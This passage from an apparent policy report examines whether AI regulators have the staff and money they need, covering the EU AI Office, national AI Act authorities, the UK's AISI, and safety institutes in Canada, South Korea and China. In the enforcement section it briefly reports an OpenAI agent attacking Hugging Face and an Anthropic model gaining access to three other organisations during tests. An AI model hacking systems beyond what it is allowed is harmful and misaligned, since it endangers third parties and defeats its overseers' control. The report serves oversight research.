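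Criticism of UK oversight also extends beyond funding. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. The committee called for tests of how the financial system would cope with a shock caused by AI, and for clearer guidance on how consumer protection rules apply. A larger budget would help these bodies run such tests, but they could have decided to run them without one.

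Regulators could also borrow expertise from AISI. For example, the institute could test whether a model tends to give dangerous medical advice, and the medicines regulator could decide whether the law allows a product that relies on the model. But specialists lent to a regulator cannot test the next frontier model at the same time, and developers may become less willing to share models voluntarily if AISI's findings lead directly to penalties.

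In his October speech, Narayan said that the laws Parliament passed to protect children in factories had "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills, which he said were too few for the scale of the problem. This history strongly supports funding the regulators that already have powers over AI. It applies less well to AISI, which has the experts but still lacks the right of entry that factory inspectors have.

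## Can the European Union enforce its AI Act with the staff it has?

The AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI to inspect AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and fine companies for breaking the rules. Days before these powers took effect, it had 145 staff, about half of them in its safety and compliance teams. That is enough to question every leading developer, but probably too few to investigate several at once. The national authorities that must enforce the rest of the AI Act are further behind, and in early 2026 most EU countries had not yet designated theirs.

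### Who enforces what

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many kinds of work. A system is a product that uses AI, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls enforcement a hybrid because the European Commission alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems.

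All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems that are already on sale. They can request documents, test the systems and impose fines. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors who check certain high-risk systems before sale.

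A 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved oversight of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The table shows the resulting division of oversight, based on the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Rules | Who enforces them | From |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
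| Bans and transparency rules, where one company makes both the system and its model, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans and transparency rules for most other systems | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Mostly national authorities | 2 August 2028 |

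The AI Office is responsible for overseeing ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. If a French start-up builds a hiring tool on the same model, the French authorities are responsible for overseeing the tool.

### What each power demands of the staff

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers over model developers as a sequence, from asking questions to ordering a model off the market. Information requests come first and take the least work. The Office can require a developer to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on its models. By late August the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If a lawyer and an engineer each needed two weeks for one company's answers, 30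 sets would take 120 weeks of work, or nearly three years for one person. The safety and compliance teams can manage that, but noticing what a company has left out is harder.

An evaluation takes far more work. The AI Office can begin one if the documents leave questions open, or if its Scientific Panel of outside experts issues a formal alert about a serious risk. It can then demand access to the model, including the source code. Its staff or contractors have to design tests, run them somewhere secure and review the results, as AISI and CAISSI did for Kimi K3. Unlike those two institutes, they also have to follow a legal procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

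If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to comply, reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also negotiate commitments from the developer, which the Commission can then make legally binding. Either way, an engineer has to judge whether the proposed fix would work. Recalling an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would achieve little once people have downloaded it.

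Fines require the most legal work. The maximum for a model developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company facing a fine that large will contest every step. The August regulation covers companies' access to the Commission's file and their written replies to its preliminary findings, so the Office's lawyers must prepare each case assuming the company will read the evidence.

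The AI Office tries to avoid much of this work. European Commission guidance describes technical compliance dialogues, in which staff discuss safety practices with a developer, as "a first tool of choice". The Office also relies on a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their obligations. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and that non-signatories can expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has not, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The code saves staff time if companies follow it, but someone still has to check that they do.

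### Staff numbers since 2025

Around September 2025, the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160. By late July 2026 it had 145, about 15 short of the target seven months after the deadline.

| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Compliance unit |
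|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | more than 125 | not stated | not stated |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 | not stated |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 |

The June figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit seems to have shrunk slightly over the summer. Soares gives 38 people, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from the same week, gives 36. A few people may have left, or vacancies and temporary staff may have been counted differently.

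The European Commission's count of 145 AI Office staff overstates how many people do oversight, because it includes administrative assistants and people who promote European AI or work on international policy. The 72 people in the safety and compliance units are a better measure. AISI, which had no law to enforce, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

Senior posts have taken especially long to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps test models, closed in December 2024. More than a year and a half later, around the end of July 2026, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The Commission also pays well below industry rates and requires staff to be EU citizens, which slows recruitment further.

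### The 38 extra posts

Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts for the AI Office, and that they depended on the EU budget for 2027. The posts would increase the office's staff of 145 by about a quarter, but it is too early to include them in the total. News reports at the end of July made the increase sound more certain. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* described recruitment as already under way.

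The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amending law, gives the same number, and the posts come with new duties. For the systems it took over from national authorities, the Office would inspect documents and training data, supervise tests in real conditions, handle serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. It would also assess some of these systems before they went on sale. The proposal added an EU-level regulatory sandbox from 2028, which the final law makes optional, according to a European Parliament summary.

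The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents, 15 of them from the AI Office's existing staff. If the plan goes ahead, about 130 of the Office's present 145 staff would be left for its original tasks. About five of the 15 would be contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, which investigations of model developers also need.

In its November 2025 financial statement, the Commission described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", meaning it saw no shortage of staff for the work on models. But the Office could not open a formal case until nine months later, so the Commission made this judgment before it had any formal cases to staff.

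Postponing the high-risk rules gives the Office more time to hire, because much of the new work won't arrive until December 2027. Since August, though, the Office has already had to check that the big developers' chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine. According to the European Commission, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Complaints about these matters could easily outnumber those about the risks of frontier models.

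### What the Office costs

Transformer puts the AI Office's early funding at €46.5 million, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations. That was less than half of the £100 million the UK launched AISI with. The Office's current total is harder to establish because it is part of the Commission, and under the amending law alone, its money would come from three EU budget lines that also pay for other things.

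In the law's financial statement, the Commission allows €940,000 a year for five officials, or €188,000 each, and €4.86 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, or about €101,000 each. At those rates, 145 people would cost between €15 million and €27 million a year, depending on how many are officials. The early €46.5 million would cover roughly two to three years of that, with nothing left for computing or outside testers. AISI's £60 million a year, or about €68 million, also covers computing and research grants, so the two bodies' spending on staff differs by less than their headline figures do.

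The proposed 53 posts would cost €7.7 million in 2027, including €500,000 for operations that the Commission had already set aside for the Office. The Commission planned to take most of the 2027 money from the AI part of its Digital Europe Programme, which supports the development and use of AI in Europe. The extra oversight would therefore compete for money with the EU's spending on its AI industry. The Commission expected no money from fees, although large online platforms pay a fee towards their own supervision.

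### How many people it would need

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff between them. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain's lower figure covers a narrower task, because the compliance unit also works on AI systems.

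| Estimate | Comparable staff, July 2026 | Shortfall | Yearly cost of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss: 200 for safety and compliance | 72 | 128 | €13–24 million |
| Pour Demain: 160 for general-purpose models by 2030 | 38 to 72 | 88 to 122 | €9–23 million |

Pour Demain's range depends on how much of the compliance unit's time goes to models. The costs use the Commission's rates and exclude computing and contractors. Voss made his estimate almost a year before the Commission proposed giving the Office new systems to supervise, so his figure of 200 does not account for them. Both estimates predate the incidents of summer 2026.

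The EU seems able to afford more staff, but hiring them looks difficult. The whole AI Office grew by about two people a month between September 2025 and July 2026. At that pace, it would gain about 106 people by the end of 2030. The safety and compliance units would pass 160 people only if they received nearly all of them.

Five members of the European Parliament, including Voss, warned the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. There is less agreement about what a small Office should do first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology wants it to look at discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU rules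 on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Voss hopes the Office will avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators.

Touzet's approach suits the rules on models, because a handful of developers could cause the worst harms and national authorities cannot investigate them under those rules. It suits the Office's new work on chatbots less well. If the safety unit spends all its time on cyberattacks, nobody else can handle a complaint that a leading chatbot manipulates its users, since the amending law has taken most such cases away from national authorities.

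### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first responded to the summer's hacking incidents by talking to the developers. On 31 July its officials said they were discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog". His complaint shows that the AI Office could find out little on its own, a year after the rules for these developers took effect.

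The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia followed in August and were its first regulatory move under the Act. In October, Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office could back its requests with the threat of a fine, whereas AISI could only have asked again. It's too early to tell whether the answers were any better.

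On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Office's only public action against developers had been to ask them questions.

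That isn't slow by the Commission's standards. The Digital Services Act's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The platform team also had more staff, some with years of experience in competition cases.

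The two investigations would strain the AI Office. If each took ten people full time, they would occupy more than a quarter of the staff in the safety and compliance units. Those units also have to read replies from the other companies, hold dialogues with developers and deal with reports from the public. In August the Office opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These are easy ways to gather information, but they give staff more to read.

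The main legal question is whether the AI Act covers the two companies' incidents, and more staff would not settle it. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the incidents are exempt because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission knew before the incidents that companies found the exemption unclear, and in November 2025 it promised guidance as a priority. The Office could spend a year on the cases and lose them if the lawyers are right. Even if the Act does apply, the Commission will need its best engineers to prove what went wrong inside the two laboratories.

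In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reports. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. Virkkunen told the Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. Developers can still delay or argue about the terms, but they now risk a fine if they refuse.

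### What outside experts supply

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office on which models carry the greatest risks and how to test them, and national authorities can also ask for their help. Their alerts can give the Office grounds for an evaluation. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

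The panel's greatest value is probably that it includes people the Commission could not hire as staff because they aren't EU citizens, such as the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No more than three members can come from any one country, which spreads the places widely but may have kept out strong candidates from countries with many experts.

Most panel members have university jobs and serve renewable two-year terms. If all 60 gave the panel one day a week, they would provide the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. At one day a month, they would provide about three. They can tell the Office that a developer's test is weak or suggest a better one, but they can't do the Office's daily work. Abate is also on the panel, so counting him as both an adviser and a panel member would overstate the help available.

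For longer jobs, the Commission also wants to use a pool of specialised AI safety companies, according to Bertuzzi. These contractors can run tests without waiting for a Commission recruitment competition. But Christoph warns that very few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and developers may want to hire the same companies. The Office would also need its own staff to defend the results in court.

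### National authorities

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list showed national contact points for eight of the 27 countries. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) counted nine countries that had officially designated their authorities and ten that were in the process of doing so. The other eight had not settled on a proposal.

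The AI Act requires countries to give the national authorities that enforce it adequate resources, but sets no minimum budget or number of posts. A country could therefore add AI to an existing regulator's duties without hiring anyone and still claim to have complied. In August 2026, a year after the deadline for designating these authorities, the Commission was still telling governments that enforcement depended on designating them properly and funding them adequately.

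Delays in designating national authorities and assessors have already helped to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission cited these delays, along with missing technical standards, when it proposed the postponement. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply in December 2027, so someone turned down for a job by a faulty hiring program will have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

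In the meantime, national authorities have had to enforce the bans and transparency rules for most systems since August 2026, and each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox of its own by 2 August 2027. Sandboxes need the same specialists as enforcement, so a small authority with only two engineers may have nobody left to inspect products if it assigns both to the sandbox.

### One regulator in Poland, fourteen bodies in France

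Poland plans to create a single new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. Króliński found that only Lithuania had also chosen a single authority, and that Lithuania was using an existing one. France plans to involve 14 bodies.

The Polish government argues that separate teams in every regulator would cost too much and compete for the same few specialists. Comparing France with Poland supports this. Five specialists in each of France's 14 bodies would make 70, almost twice as many as in the AI Office's safety unit, and would cost about €7 million a year at the Commission's rate for contract staff. Five specialists in a single Polish body would cost about €500,000 a year at the same rate, but they would have to cover everything from medical software to credit scoring.

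France's arrangement makes better use of regulators' knowledge of their own industries. But its 14 bodies may interpret the same rules differently, and a company whose product spans several industries may have to deal with more than one of them. Poland has tried to make up for its new commission's lack of industry knowledge by giving seats to the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators.

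Objections over cost have already weakened the design of Poland's AI regulator. Early drafts of the law gave the regulator a separate office with its own legal status. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and by February 2026 the draft had placed the supporting staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The regulator would be legally independent of the minister's policies but would depend on the minister for its staff and budget. If the minister was unhappy with the regulator, the ministry could leave its vacancies unfilled without changing its legal powers.

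The draft would also let companies request a binding opinion on how the AI Act applies to their product. This would help small companies that don't know whether their software counts as high-risk, but each opinion would take up a specialist's time, and the regulator couldn't control how many requests it received. An advisory council of 9 to 15 outside experts is supposed to help fill gaps in expertise, but its members would be unpaid, so the regulator could hardly expect much regular work from them. The draft had not reached the Polish parliament when Króliński described it in March.

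Pooling specialists in one office, as Poland intends, seems the better choice for a country with few of them. France is better placed to spread its experts across 14 bodies, provided those bodies can borrow experts from one another. Both arrangements need posts. If Poland's single office had no staff, the country would have nobody to turn to, whereas France's existing regulators could at least use their other powers.

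### The record of data protection authorities

The EU already shares enforcement of its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), among national authorities, which must cooperate when a case crosses borders. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads the case. If that authority is short of staff, people in all the other countries may have to wait for its decision. Christoph writes that fragmentation has slowed enforcement across the 27 countries, and that some authorities have drawn criticism for inadequate resources and inconsistent decisions. The EU has since adopted new procedural rules for cross-border cases.

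For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids this problem because the Commission handles every case itself, so no country can attract OpenAI or Google by promising a weak AI regulator. For most AI systems, however, the Act again relies on national authorities. Marcelin cites researchers who expect this to produce uneven enforcement. A European AI Board, with one representative from each country, advises and coordinates, but it can't provide inspectors to authorities that lack them.

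National enforcement of the AI Act starts from a weaker position than GDPR enforcement did. Most member states had run data protection authorities for years before the GDPR took effect in 2018, while many had not chosen an AI authority by the AI Act's deadline. Data protection experts are also easier to find than people who can test an AI system, because much data protection work is legal.

The amending law moves systems to the AI Office, and one of the Commission's reasons was that countries struggled to find specialists. The Commission's estimate of 53 full-time equivalents is about what the 27 countries would use if each assigned two people to the same work, so a central team could cost no more and handle difficult cases much better. That depends on the Office filling the posts. It became responsible for these systems in August 2026, when the 38 additional posts still depended on the 2027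 budget.

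## What do other governments spend on AI oversight?

Canada has promised its AI safety institute C$100 million since 2024, roughly what the UK's AISI spends in a year. South Korea's testing institute belongs to a much larger research organisation, and China leaves much of the work to companies and state-linked laboratories, so a single budget figure would be a poor guide to either country's spending.

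### Seven countries compared

The table covers seven countries outside the US, the UK and the EU. A dash means the table has no figure, though the government may well have published one. Most of the legal details for Asia come from Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared national policies as they stood on 15 August 2026.

| Country | Main body | Money and staff | Role or legal position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
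| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, then another C$50 million | Research, testing and guidance | November 2024, June 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | — (reportedly short of staff) | Not a regulator, but a general AI law is in force | November 2024, January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | — | A 2025 law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for companies | August 2026 |
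| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | — | Voluntary frameworks | August 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | — | Data protection law, with AI governance still developing | August 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | — | Rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like chatbots | August 2026 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | — | Safety research with Canada and other partners | July 2026 |

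A large AI budget does not necessarily mean large spending on oversight. Singapore has committed S$1 billion over five years to AI, and S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training, but most of this supports research and industry.

Public supercomputers could still help testers. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 advanced processors, while the Federation of American Scientists suggested 128 to 512 for a secure American testing cluster. A Japanese tester with similar needs would use about 2–8% of the machine, if it could get access and the machine was secure enough.

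### Canada's grants

Canada launched its AI safety institute with a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7–8 million, slightly less than Congress gives CAISSI. The Canadian institute is also called CAISI, the name the American centre used until autumn 2026.

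*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published in June 2026, includes the second C$50 million. It does not specify how many years the money covers. If it covers five, as the first C$50 million does, the institute will have C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap, about as much as CAISSI had in fiscal 2026.

The new money is about 2% of the C$2.3 billion that Riehl (2026) reports for Canada's AI strategy in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the government set aside C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses.

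Other bodies do much of the institute's work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a dedicated office in the ministry that leads on policy and international work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds academics, including ten projects announced in June 2025 on topics such as misinformation and trustworthy models. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, began 13 projects, including some on deepfake detection and AI agents.

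This is a cheap way to use Canada's strong AI researchers, many of whom would never take a government job. It is less suited to urgent tests. AISI and CAISSI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, but a professor with a two-year grant to study dialect bias can't drop that work to test a new model. Part of the new C$50 million is for evaluating models and tracking new risks, which should give Canada more capacity for urgent tests if the institute hires its own testers.

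The institute will also need access to the models. When the institute launched, the government hadn't decided whether to seek tests before their release, a senior official told The Logic. The government has since signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada joined other countries and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI in the declaration in November 2026. In its June strategy, the government promises to work with frontier companies, but the listed safety measures don't include a legal right to inspect their models.

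One of those measures is a promise of "transparent evaluations". In July the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published advice on what evaluators should disclose. If the institute follows its own advice, other governments will be able to use its results. CAISSI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its reports.

### South Korea's institute and its AI law

South Korea separates AI testing from regulation. Its AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, took effect in January 2026. Its AI Safety Institute opened more than a year earlier within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory.

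The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, told companies that it was not a regulator and would not obstruct their expansion abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The institute launched a consortium with 24 Korean companies and research bodies on the same day. Companies may share more with a tester that cannot punish them, but a tester that promises to help them sell abroad may find it awkward to publish a bad result about one of them.

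Asia Business Daily also reported that the institute had too few staff and linked the shortage to its place inside ETRI. A host laboratory can supply buildings, computers and specialists that don't appear in the institute's own budget, but it can also restrict what the institute hires and buys.

From 26 to 29 January 2026, the Korea AI Safety Institute hosted an exchange with the US State Department on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It presented tests of agents in sealed environments, software that automatically writes test questions about such weapons, and work on attempts to get round safeguards in several languages. The visitors also went to South Korea's defence research agency. Civilian testers rarely know enough about weapons to judge a model's answers on these subjects, so access to defence scientists may be worth more to the institute than a modest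 budget increase.

### China's filing system and laboratories

China's main tool is registration. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to do a security assessment and file their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries, lists later Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and on human-like chatbots, along with official guidance on agents.

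China's system puts much of the cost on companies, which have to prepare the assessments that officials review. The regulator can handle many filings with a small technical staff, but it has the same weakness as New York's DIGIT because it relies on what companies submit. Unlike AISI, it has legal power over the services it reviews.

State-linked laboratories supply much of China's technical expertise in AI oversight. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published the second version of a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. Research budgets probably fund this work, so the regulator's budget alone would understate what China spends on oversight.

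### The November 2026 comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, assessed countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then placed it in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S at the top to D. They did not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking.

Funding appears mainly in an indicator on resources and implementation capacity. One of its seven questions is whether the government has published a dedicated budget or funding programme for AI governance. A yes counts the same for Canada's C$10 million a year as for AISI's £60 million, and staff numbers don't count.

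The tier rules make this a weak test of funding. To reach tier A, the second highest, a country needs a permanent governance body, mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI, and one further item. That item could be a public budget, but it could also be AI training for civil servants, so a country can reach tier A without publishing a budget. A country with a public budget and none of the other items would get a D. At least three of the seven questions concern the government's own AI, which has little to do with overseeing developers.

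The comparison is more informative about what countries do. It treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and the share of countries that have them varies a great deal:

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent checks and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
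| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

Countries do best at tasks that officials and committees can carry out, and worse at testing, which the World Internet Conference says depends more directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income ones. The three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, did about as well as the upper-middle-income group, but three countries are too few to generalize from.

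Even the testing result probably overstates what some governments do. A country can reach tier A on adversarial testing if its "domestic institutions" have published two kinds of result, and companies' own model documents count as evidence. A country with a leading developer could therefore reach the tier without employing any public testers. EU regulations also count for France, Germany and Italy, so these countries get credit for duties that the AI Office in Brussels enforces.

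Relying on public documents can also make a country's score too low. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks it. A country whose intelligence agency tests models in secret would get no points for that work, and a government with a poor website might lose points for work it does well.

Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, including the Beijing institute that maintains ForesightSafety Bench, so some of the writers were assessing a system they belong to. But one of the three leaders was a Cambridge researcher, and narrow factual questions leave less room for favouritism than a general score would. The researchers recorded a document and web address for each judgement, so outsiders could check the judgements if the organisation published the full records.

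### Countries that cannot test models

A government without testers can read developers' safety documents, use another country's results or run publicly available tests itself. Even a long test costs only a few thousand dollars, and AISI's testing software is free. The bigger obstacle is finding people who can run the tests and judge the transcripts.

Such a country doesn't need to repeat every test run elsewhere. A model's ability to attack a computer network is much the same in Nairobi as in London, so a published British result is useful to Kenya. But British results may not show how a model answers medical questions in Swahili, or whether its safeguards work in that language. A small testing team would do best to concentrate on local languages and uses, and leave tests of the most dangerous abilities to institutes with more staff.

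Countries that rely on another government's test results get them only while that government has access to the models and chooses to publish. In June 2026, some experts and policymakers privately feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety, according to *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (Nichols, 2026). In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. The request lasted only 17 days, but it could have deprived every country that relies on AISI's findings of early warning about those models.

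### The international network of institutes

Governments announced a network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Canada listed ten members in 2025: itself, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

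The network's members mostly share methods. They published joint test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools in February 2025, and AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents in July 2025. Singapore and the UK led tests in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia lead research on the risks of AI-generated content. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

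Cooperation between institutes can save significant money because they don't each have to build the same test. Shared methods also make results easier to compare, so a Kenyan official can tell whether a Japanese test and a British one measured the same thing. Institutes can also cover more languages together than any could alone, because no single team speaks them all.

Sharing results is harder, because a company that trusts one institute with an unreleased model may not want nine others to see the findings. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin with joint evaluations and gradually explore recognising one another's results. To restrict a model based on a foreign test, a regulator would still need its own legal power to do so, and its own experts to defend the test if the developer challenged it.

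The network also leaves out most of the world. Kenya was the only African country on Canada's list, which did not include China, India or any Latin American country. Non-members can use what the network publishes, but they have no say in which languages or risks it studies first. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI development. If the two groups adopt different tests, a country without its own testers may have to choose between results it cannot check.

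## Why do governments struggle to hire and keep AI experts?

Any government can download AISI's testing software for free, but it has to compete with AI companies for people who can use it. The companies pay much more and often give their staff shares. Governments also make it harder to hire and keep experts through slow recruitment, citizenship rules and insecure senior posts. AISI grew quickly despite these obstacles, so it is the best guide to which ones a government can remove.

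### Pay for technical staff

Published pay figures are hard to compare because some are salaries, some are shares and some are the employer's total cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares only base pay for senior technical roles. The AI Office pays $52,000–109,000 and AISI $126,000–175,000. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pays $200,000–340,000, and leading AI companies pay $241,000–422,000 in their European offices. The company figures come from websites where employees report their own pay, so they are less reliable than the official scales.

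Other sources give a wider range of figures. Transformer took the AI Office's salary range from job adverts, and AISI states its own salary range in a 2026 advert, *Research Engineer*. Mahmood sets out the federal pay limits. PYMNTS, in *AI Startups*, and Shibu (2026), in *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*, report company salaries from federal filings. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, covers stock compensation, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gives Anthropic's monthly cost per employee.

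| Employer | Yearly amount per person | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, 2025 adverts | $55,000–120,000 | Salary, with very little tax |
| AISI, most offers in a 2026 advert | £65,000–145,000 (about $85,000–189,000) | Salary and technical allowance, without pension |
| US government, ordinary scale, 2025 | Up to $195,200 | Salary |
| US government, ordinary scale with extras, 2025 | Up to $250,600 | Salary, awards and bonuses |
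| Anthropic, 14 technical staff, 2025 | $300,000–690,000 | Base salary |
| OpenAI, research scientists, February 2026 | $245,000–685,000 | Base salary |
| OpenAI, average employee, February 2026 | $1.5 million | Shares only |
| Anthropic, average employee, November 2026 | More than $1.2 million | Cost to the company |

The top salary on the ordinary US government scale is below the bottom of OpenAI's range for research scientists. Shares make the gap much wider, although an average across 4,000 employees can hide big differences between them. Anthropic's $1.2 million is a cost to the employer, so it is better compared with the $351,000 that the Institute for Progress estimates for a federal specialist, and is about 3.4 times as much.

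Tax narrows the pay gap between the two European bodies. For someone who would otherwise pay 40% tax, a tax-free $120,000 is worth $200,000 before tax, slightly more than the top of AISI's range. EU staff do pay some tax, so the true value is lower, but pay alone probably doesn't explain why AISI has hired so much faster than the AI Office.

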